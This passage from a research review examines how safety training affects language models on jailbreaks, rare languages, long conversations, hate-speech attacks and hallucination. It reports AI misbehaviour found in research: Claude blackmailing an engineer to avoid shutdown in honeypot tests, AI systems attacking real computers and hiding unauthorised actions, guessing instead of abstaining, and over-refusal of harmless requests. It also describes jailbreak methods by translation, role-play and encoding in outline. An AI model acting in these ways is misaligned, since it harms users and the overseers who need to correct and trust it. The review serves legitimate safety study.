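With lookalikes included in training, the hardest half gave a lower ASR than the random half on both the 8B model (5.1% against 7.9%) and the 3B model (3.4% against 6.8%). It also led to more refusals of harmless lookalikes, at 49.0% against 30.0% on the 8B model and 66.2% against 52.4% on the 3B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push a model towards refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, while a broader selection teaches finer distinctions. Their results support the first claim better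 than the second, since the random half gave better separation on the 8B model but slightly worse separation on the 3B model. Choosing hard prompts seems mainly to have made the models safer by making them refuse more.

The experiment probably understates any effect of difficulty. A random half of the pool contains, on average, half of the hardest prompts, so the two training sets overlapped considerably. The rest of the pool was also very easy, as three quarters of the prompts in its easier half had drawn a harmful response at most 3 times in 64.

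The choice of harmless examples seems to matter at least as much. Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to cues that models pick up from harmful training requests. They extracted those cues and built harmless training examples around them. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", for example, sound dangerous but are routine in database programming. Training Llama 2 with these matched examples made it safer on harmful prompts, and it refused far fewer harmless requests than when it was trained with a standard set of harmless instructions.

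*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training a reasoning model to consider unsafe interpretations of a request without letting them dictate its final answer. The resulting model refused fewer harmless requests than an earlier safety-trained reasoning model, and it was more robust to attacks that supply the start of its reasoning. This suggests that refusing more is not the only way to make a model safer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models.

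### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Gupta and colleagues changed which prompts a model learned from, while Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI kept the amount of safety training the same and changed what counted as a good response. Their method, safe-completion training, multiplies a response's helpfulness score by its safety score. Its training examples show the model how to answer fully, give general guidance without the operational details, or refuse and suggest an alternative.

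When a model should have refused a request, training that rewards correct refusals penalizes a vague overview as much as a complete recipe. Safe-completion training can give the overview partial credit, so even a model that misjudges the request has an incentive to leave out the most dangerous details.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The models were identical except that one learned by refusal training and the other by safe completions. The researchers gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four responses to each prompt. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent and graded the responses.

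| Intent of the prompt | Safety with safe completions | Helpfulness of the safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher on a scale of 1 to 4 |

The dual-use row is the best evidence that training improved judgement. On these borderline requests, the model became safer and slightly more helpful. Extra refusals would have raised safety but lowered helpfulness, because a bare refusal scores only 1 out of 4.

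The large gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model could gain more than a point by refusing the same requests more constructively. A refusal that adds safety advice scores 2, and one that offers useful alternatives scores 3. Among the malicious prompts, safety fell slightly on those about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

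Human reviewers reached similar conclusions about the two models. Without seeing OpenAI's policy, they compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, versus 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and more often found it more helpful (53% of comparisons, versus 30% for the other). The share of responses they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. The three-point difference in safe rates understates this improvement because it treats borderline and dangerous lapses alike.

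The safety gains did not extend to every dual-use subject. Yuan and colleagues separately tested the two models on 620 prompts about biological risk, where most of the dangerous requests could also come from a legitimate researcher. The models were equally safe, although the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. OpenAI's released models differed more. Among unsafe responses to these prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also newer, more capable and trained on different data, so safe completions may explain only part of the difference.

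The prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and nobody searched for attacks on the two models. General guidance could also help an attacker who asks follow-up questions, and grading one response at a time can't measure that. The experiment is therefore better evidence about borderline requests than about determined attackers.

### Training on cases like the test

Training can also fail by improving a model only on situations like those in its training data. Anthropic studied this problem in a different kind of hard case, where an AI agent has a reason to do something harmful that nobody asked for. In one fictional scenario, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can try blackmail. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it gives the model an opportunity to misbehave.

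In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses using temporary instructions that encouraged openness and respect for rules, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses more often explained why the harmful option was wrong.

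Finally, they tried a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, rather than Claude, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over honeypots about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
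|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and it generalised better. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on Anthropic's automated assessment, which checks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on the separate audits.

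Changing the situation was not enough by itself. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave and why. Training on the advice without this rewriting reduced misbehaviour only to 19%, barely better than no added training. The reasons in the responses seem to account for most of the gain on the honeypots, while the change of situation probably helped the model behave well elsewhere. This is an inference, because Kutasov and colleagues did not test every combination of the two.

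Anthropic trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very unlike those dilemmas, however, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The two models differ in other ways too, but a developer looking only at the blackmail test would not have seen the gap. Kutasov and colleagues consider training against a test risky because it makes failures harder to detect without removing them.

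Variety helped even when it was superficial. Another experiment kept the users' harmful requests unchanged but added more complicated system prompts and descriptions of available tools, which the model never needed. The model improved faster on the honeypots than it did with plain conversations alone, and the effect was small but significant.

These results concern an agent's own conduct rather than its response to a harmful request, so they may not transfer directly to jailbreaks. Honeypots also measure only harmful acts, so an agent that declined to do anything would score perfectly.

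### Limits of broader training

Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. When two models were trained on different documents about how they should behave and then on identical fine-tuning examples, they adopted different values.

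OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), its researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing a good action over a bad one. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI chose badly, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three to reason about maths and code, with no safety training.

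On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests of agents, the three were about equal overall. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

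The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so explanations don't guarantee that training will carry over. The results may differ from Anthropic's because OpenAI's models had no safety training to build on, and because its documents described particular choices rather than a model's whole character. The choice of test also matters, since blackmail was one of only two conversation tests on which OpenAI's good and bad examples led to clearly different behaviour, with the good examples ahead. Anthropic's figure of 19% is also for blackmail, which may be unusually responsive to this kind of training.

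Anthropic's interpretability team has since been more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for every released model since Opus 4.5, so broader training has not been enough to prevent serious failures in new situations. The methods may still have made a difference, since nobody knows how an otherwise identical model trained without them would have behaved.

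### Hard examples from more than one source

A developer can aim at hard cases and still train broadly by requiring progress on several kinds of hard case. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this with AI agents that invented training methods for small open models. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and hallucination. For each one, the agents tried to improve a model on three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues checked the result on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

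The jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three ways: with an added string of text, a role-play persona or a rewording. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one each method closed, then combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, an ordinary average gives it 53%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving only on the benchmarks where improvement was easy.

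The leading method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, though these were far smaller than frontier models. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that damaged general knowledge, maths or the ability to follow instructions, but a model could pass those checks and still refuse a novelist's request because it resembled a jailbreak.

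The evidence favours using both hard examples and broader training, for different purposes. Hard examples can sharply reduce failures of the kind they represent, and Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem such as one particular jailbreak. Varied situations and good explanations make the gains more likely to extend to cases that nobody collected, although OpenAI's results and Lindsey's assessment show that the gains often don't extend that far. Judgement seems to depend more on the harmless examples and the reward than on how hard the harmful prompts are. OpenAI's model became both safer and more helpful on dual-use requests without any extra safety training, while Gupta and colleagues' hardest prompts did not make their models any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

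The two approaches would be easy to combine. Gupta and colleagues could pair their hardest prompts with safe completions that explain what the model will and won't help with, instead of whatever safe response the model produced. A stronger model could write completions for the prompts that never got a safe response, so that the training data would include the most extreme cases. If the ASR then fell on new kinds of jailbreak while the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful stayed near the original 22.4%, the model would have learned to judge hard cases better.

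## Rare kinds of input

An input can be hard for a model even if nobody designed it to be. An employee in Lagos who wants a forged doctor's note might ask for one in Yoruba because they speak it at home. If safety training contained thousands of similar requests in English and none in Yoruba, the model may refuse the request in English but help with it in Yoruba.

Researchers who build image classifiers ran into this problem years before chatbots became popular. Their work shows how an average can hide it and how training can make it worse or better.

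### Failures that an average conceals

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning that it gave an X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than one without 87% of the time. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model seems to have learned to detect the tube, so it did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were in danger.

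This is hidden stratification, in which a good average for a category hides failure on a subgroup that nobody has labelled. Another model found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures in the test were subtle, so a model could have missed all of those and still found about 93% overall.

Rare subgroups are not always hard. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but a model detected those images best (AUC 0.98), because metal is easy to see. It did worst on degenerative joint disease (0.76), which was far more common but subtler and less reliably labelled.

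Someone can find a hidden subgroup only by thinking of it in advance, noticing a pattern in the errors, or using an algorithm that groups similar images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried such an algorithm, which picked out the chest drains but did not separate the subgroups in the bone images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that audits based on recorded patient attributes still miss failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded.

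### Adversarial training helps some classes more than others

Adversarial training trains a classifier on images with tiny, deliberate changes so that it learns to withstand them. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu, Liu and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs split equally among ten classes. The table shows the two classes that were easiest before adversarial training and the two that were hardest.

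| Class | Errors under attack, before | Errors under attack, after | Errors on normal images, before | Errors on normal images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100% | 34.3% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Ship | 100% | 40.8% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Dog | 100% | 66.4% | 10.0% | 26.9% |
| Cat | 100% | 82.7% | 11.3% | 34.8% |

The training made cars far more robust and cats only slightly more robust. The classes were the same size, so rarity can't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues studied a simpler case mathematically, with two classes of points, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. They proved that the linear classifier with the lowest overall error under attack puts its boundary closer to the harder class than an ordinary classifier does, so it makes fewer mistakes on the easy class and more on the hard one.

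Percentage points exaggerate part of the difference between classes. On normal images, the error rate rose by 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 for cars, but the increases in log-odds were similar, at 1.4 and 1.3. The same comparison isn't possible for attacked images, because every class started with a 100% error rate and cats may already have been much further than cars from being classified correctly.

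Xu and colleagues proposed a training method that limits how far any class can fall behind the average. Other methods followed, including one in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) that reduced the differences between classes. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the results as unsatisfactory.

### Training for the worst group

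Training normally minimises the average loss, where loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired one. If group *g* makes up a share *w*_g of the training data and has an average loss of *L*_g, the ordinary objective is to

minimise *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*_m*L*_m.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) ignores the shares and considers only the group with the highest loss:

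minimise max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*_m).

Suppose 90% of the training requests for forged doctor's notes are in English and 10% are in Yoruba, and a developer has to choose between two versions of a model.

| | Loss in English | Loss in Yoruba | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Version B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The ordinary objective favours version A, since 0.19 is less than 0.22. Group DRO favours version B, which is much better in Yoruba but has twice the loss in English.

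In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method on photographs of birds and celebrities. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appeared in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed one on land. A model could therefore do well on average by using the background. In the celebrity photographs, the model had to classify hair colour, and the smallest group was blond men.

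| Accuracy | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Portraits, average | Portraits, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary objective, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Group DRO alone helped with the birds but not the portraits. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, so the training loss is close to zero in all groups and group DRO hardly differs from ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting everything. With the penalty, ordinary training does poorly on the rare group, while group DRO does well on it with little loss of average accuracy.

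The method requires a group label for every training example. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists later methods that need fewer labels, some of which look for the examples that are hardest for a model, much as Gupta and colleagues did with jailbreak prompts. But it warns that a model may fail on groups that don't match anything its developers recorded. Developers can easily label prompts by language, for example, but they can't label them by a pattern nobody has noticed.

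### Whether the gap between languages closes

For language models, whether gains from safety training hold on rare inputs depends on the kind of input. The safety gap between English and other languages has narrowed in some recent models, at least in percentage points. Long conversations show less sign of progress, and the clearest comparison of attacks on different social groups shows a widening gap.

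Low-resource languages are those with little text available for training. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that learning from human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. If both groups had started at a harmful rate of 10%, training would have lowered it to 5.5% in high-resource languages and 8% in low-resource ones, creating a gap between them.

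In a more recent comparison, *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested two successive releases of Apertus, a Swiss open model with 8 billion parameters. To make the test prompts, they replaced the dangerous words in harmful English prompts with blanks, translated the rest and then filled the blanks in again. This produced prompts in 44 languages from WildGuardMix, a public collection, and in 60 from HarmBench.

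| Attack success rate | English | Translated | Gap in points | Translated rate ÷ English rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, first release | 4.3% | 10.5% | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| WildGuardMix, version 1.5 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| HarmBench, first release | 8.5% | 10.1% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| HarmBench, version 1.5 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.9 | – |

On WildGuardMix, the gap between the failure rates on translated and English prompts shrank by two thirds in percentage points, but the ratio between them grew. The model's log-odds improved by 1.9 in English and 1.4 in translation, so the rarer languages benefited somewhat less. The ratio is imprecise because the English failure rate of 0.7% is only three or four failures in 500 prompts. Some of the gap comes from wording rather than language, because the translated prompts included paraphrases, which caused more failures than the main translations on WildGuardMix.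 On HarmBench, the gap hardly changed.

Version 1.5 also refused far more harmless prompts built from the same WildGuardMix templates: refusals rose from 12.2% to 29.6%. This probably overstates the problem, since human reviewers agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time.

The improvement was also much smaller when a rare input was combined with an attack. Neuwinger and colleagues adapted some HarmBench prompts to local cultures by naming real groups and institutions. These prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time against the first release and 1.8% against version 1.5. With a standard jailbreak added, the rates were 31.8% and 24.6%. The improvement in log-odds was 0.4 with the jailbreak, compared with 2.0 without it.

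Models aren't always safest in English. On HarmBench, Olmo 3.1 32B failed on none of the English prompts and 13.7% of the translated ones, but Llama 3.3 70B failed on 13.0% of the English prompts and only 5.3% of the translated ones. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found that models gave less harmful help in Korean than in English, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. When they removed the jailbreak tactics from the prompts, the difference became small for closed models and reversed for open ones. Some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from jailbreak tactics working less well in translation.

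Lee and colleagues also repeated an older multilingual test, MultiJail, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, results in low-resource and high-resource languages differed by no more than about one percentage point. This is the best evidence that leading developers have mostly closed the gap on plain translated requests. But a one-point difference can still be large in relative terms if failures are rare.

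### When a model is safe because it doesn't understand

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini's failure rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. The open model Aya 101 seemed much safer in Yoruba than in English, with a failure rate 35 points lower, but it understood very little Yoruba, and a model can't help with a request it doesn't understand. A later version that learns Yoruba without matching safety training could fail more often, even though it has lost none of its existing protections. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern with encoded requests.

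This study and *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tests how models respond to children, each measure models at a single point in time. Two small Llama models did much worse in Urdu than in English, while stronger models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, were more stable in other languages. This suggests that the gap narrows once a model understands a language well, but the comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from that of general ability.

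In one experiment in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) isolated the effect of safety training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary instructions. They asked both copies harmless questions that sounded sensitive, and had another model choose the more helpful answer. It chose the copy without safety training in 57.9% of comparisons in English, but only 41.6% on average in four other languages. The English safety data therefore reduced helpfulness most in English, probably because it had less effect on the model's behavior in the other languages.

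Yoon and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared released models with copies from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. In most of the non-English languages they tested, safety training protected users less than it did in English and also reduced helpfulness more. A higher refusal rate in a rare language is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to recognise harm in that language.

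One possible explanation is that a model's internal representation of harm is tied to English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly linked to the internal patterns that harmful English prompts produce, although this evidence is correlational. Another possible explanation is a lack of training data, but *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) argues that the amount of text in a language doesn't fully determine how much safety data it has. Local priorities also affect what data gets collected. For instance, an election led researchers to collect data on misinformation in Swahili.

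### Long conversations and unusual formats

Safety training often uses short exchanges, so a long conversation can also be a rare kind of input. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes using conversations with several turns to train small models that handle both text and images. On a separate benchmark, attack success fell at every conversation length tested, and an overall safety index rose from 0.50 to 0.81. Long conversations clearly benefited, but the index combines all lengths, so it can't be used to tell whether they became as safe as short ones.

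Anthropic's child-safety results suggest that gains from safety training haven't held on the hardest cases in frontier models. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 handled almost all single-turn requests safely but failed in more than a tenth of multi-turn conversations, so the gap persisted from one model to the next.

Other studies of long conversations measure safety but not gains from safety training. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese medical conversations, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that were safe on the first turn sometimes became unsafe later, although the simulated user used no jailbreak technique other than persistence.

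No study seems to have compared how the same model handles unusual formats before and after safety training. The best snapshot is *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on hateful requests. One of its four kinds of attack put the request into a structured data format, altered spelling or a low-resource language. Models gave a safe response to about 39% of these, compared with 7% of requests that presented the hateful claim as a logical exercise. The higher rate for unusual formats may partly reflect some models failing to decode the requests.

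### Attacks on different groups of people

Safety tests often include hate speech, but some of the groups it targets appear less often in training data than others. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, a May 2026 audit of 21 open-weight models, concludes that hate speech aimed at disabled people gets past the models' safeguards substantially more often than hate speech aimed at racial or religious groups.

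The audit's figures support this for only one model. Airavata, a model from India, complied with 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities and no more than 5.66% of those about any racial or religious group. The other models complied with an average of about 0.36% of prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 0.35% for Black people and 0.39% for Jewish people. Many of the individual rates were also too close to zero to show a trend between generations. Two judges' estimates of how often Llama-3.1-8B complied differed tenfold, at 0.11% and 1.12%.

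The audit has stronger evidence that over-refusal is uneven. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its rate across all groups. This fits Xue and colleagues' account of refusal triggers.

Brito and colleagues' test supports the claim about disability much better, because its attacks were strong enough to produce many failures. They combined hateful statements about 16 groups with invented settings and the same four kinds of jailbreak to make 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese. They then compared different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

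| Safe responses in English | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all groups | 2% | 16% |
| Standard deviation between groups | 0.4 points | 6.2 points |

The larger model responded safely to 31% of attacks on Black people, but only 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% of those on people with physical disabilities. Gaps between groups inevitably widen somewhat when rates rise from near zero. If every group had gained equally in log-odds, groups that started two standard deviations below and above the average would have reached about 10% and 21%. The actual range was wider at both ends, so the percentage scale doesn't explain all of the widening.

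These are two sizes of one model, not successive versions, so the gap may come from greater capability as well as from training. The hateful statements also differed between groups. If those about disability were subtler, they would be harder for models to recognise, however well the models protected disabled people in general. But results for disability were also below average in Portuguese, where Brito and colleagues used a different set of statements.

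External safeguards can have different weak points. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 was weakest on hate speech about sexuality, while its score on disability was close to its overall score. Using this classifier with a model would not necessarily leave disabled people the least protected.

### Gains on inputs left out of training

Training can improve responses to rare inputs even when the gap is wide. Brito and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to prefer refusals over its own harmful replies, but left out every prompt about Native Americans. Its rate of safe responses to those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%. In a second experiment, they left out logical-exercise attacks, which the model had resisted least, and its rate of safe responses to them rose from 6% to 39%. That gain is smaller in percentage points but larger in log-odds (2.3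 compared with 1.7). However, Brito and colleagues did not test harmless prompts, so the model may simply have become more likely to refuse any prompt.

Neuwinger and colleagues did test for this. They fine-tuned several models on harmful and harmless prompts in many languages, then trained them to prefer the better of their own responses. The table shows averages over the translated versions of HarmBench, which they kept out of training.

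| Model | Attack success rate, before | Attack success rate, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, first release | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% |

Apertus improved on both measures, and Llama became much safer with few extra refusals. Olmo also became safer, but with seven times as many refusals. Results improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included, and the gap with English narrowed for the models where it had been widest. However, Llama's score on a school maths test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

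Safety training probably needs to cover a variety of languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. A developer with no Yoruba examples might therefore improve safety in Yoruba more by adding examples in several other African languages than by collecting more English prompts.

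## Honesty on difficult questions

A model asked to name the first doctor to practise in a small fishing village can give the right name, abstain or guess. It can also lie, meaning it has learned the right name but gives a different one to follow a system prompt.

Training can change these behaviours separately. Training a model on more facts raises its accuracy but does not train it to abstain when it lacks the answer. Training it to abstain can lower its accuracy if it declines questions it would have answered correctly. Neither kind of training addresses a model that has learned the truth but asserts the opposite. A combined honesty score can therefore rise while one of its parts gets worse.

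### Larger models that stopped declining

The best-known warning about guessing is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They tested OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and BLOOM, an open model from the scientific community. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about places, science questions, and transformations such as rewriting a date. They then compared the models' errors with how difficult people judged the tasks to be.

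*Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a news release from Universitat Politècnica de València, reports that the models made more mistakes on tasks people found harder, but also made some on the simplest. Users therefore had to check answers at every level of difficulty, although people generally expect a machine that solves hard problems to be safe on easy ones. The newest models had improved mainly on the hard tasks and barely on the easy ones, whereas sceptics say that refusals improve mainly on easy cases.

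Recent models were much more likely than older ones to give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. People tend to decline more often as questions get harder, but the models did not. Human checking didn't make up for this, because people sometimes accepted wrong answers to tasks they recognised as difficult, even when they could say they weren't sure.

Zhou and colleagues later collected examples from four models that they had been unable to include in the study: o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On tasks from the hardest 1%, the two o1 models often reasoned for between 50 and 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These anecdotes show that the failures still happened, but not how often, because the researchers picked them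 to make a point.

Outside experts who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) praised the study but said it was already out of date when it was published. Nature had received the paper in June 2023, so the models were from that year or earlier. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist, tried some of the paper's examples on o1-preview and found it did much better on problems GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner pointed out that anagrams and long additions are unusually hard for language models, and that few people use the models for such tasks. Josep Curto noted that the people in the study were not experts in the subjects.

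These objections weaken the findings about accuracy more than the finding about abstention, because a model can learn to solve anagrams and still never abstain on the next task it can't do.

### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are like students who lose nothing for a wrong answer and so should never leave a question blank. The paper also traces hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to pretraining. A model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will inevitably produce some false ones. For example, if the training text hardly mentions a village, many surnames would fit a sentence about its first doctor equally well, and the model has no basis for choosing the right one.

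The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the habit. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, and developers tune their models to do well on these tests. If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none.

Charging for errors changes the calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right and *c* the cost of an error. The expected score for answering is

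*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

and abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 0, any guess is worth making. With *c* = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and the guess about the doctor would now score −0.6 on average. With *c* = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with *c* = 9 it is 90%. A novelist who wants a believable name might be content with the first rule, and a nurse who is checking a dose would want the last.

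The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, one model guesses and gets 8 right, while the other abstains.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

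Kalai and colleagues want test designers to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards, instead of adding more tests for hallucination. A developer whose model competes on a dozen tests that reward guessing has little reason to give up points on all of them to score better on one that doesn't.

Partial credit for admitting uncertainty may not be enough to discourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the example of WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. WildBench gives some credit for uncertainty, but its grading guide implies that "I don't know" should score lower than a fair answer with small factual errors. The survey also argues that people and AI judges who compare replies during training tend to favour confident, detailed ones.

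A developer can penalize errors in the training reward as well as in the test. This should make a model abstain more, but by itself it only changes how confident the model must be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80%, but is right only 40% of the time, will still answer. Its average score would be 0.6 if the estimate were accurate, but is actually −0.2. The penalty would correct this overconfidence better where it came up often in training than on subjects that training did not cover. Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem with refusals, where training on hard prompts mostly made the model more likely to refuse and did not help it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In the same way, a model could score well on a hallucination test by declining every question that looks obscure,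 including those it could have answered correctly.

### More knowledge and fewer abstentions

The factual test AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so an error loses 1 point and guessing raises the expected score when a model is more than 50% confident. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Claude Mythos 5.1. This is slightly below Mythos 5's score, but within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model's. Mythos 5.1 declined only about 2% of the questions. These figures imply that it answered roughly 77.5% correctly and 20.5% incorrectly.

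Mythos 5 abstained more often than Mythos 5.1. If the two models otherwise knew the same things, their similar net scores imply that Mythos 5.1 correctly answered about half of the additional questions it attempted. At that rate, extra attempts leave the net score unchanged when each error subtracts 1 point. The change would have looked like pure progress on a test that counted only correct answers, and like a clear step back on one that subtracted 3 points per error.

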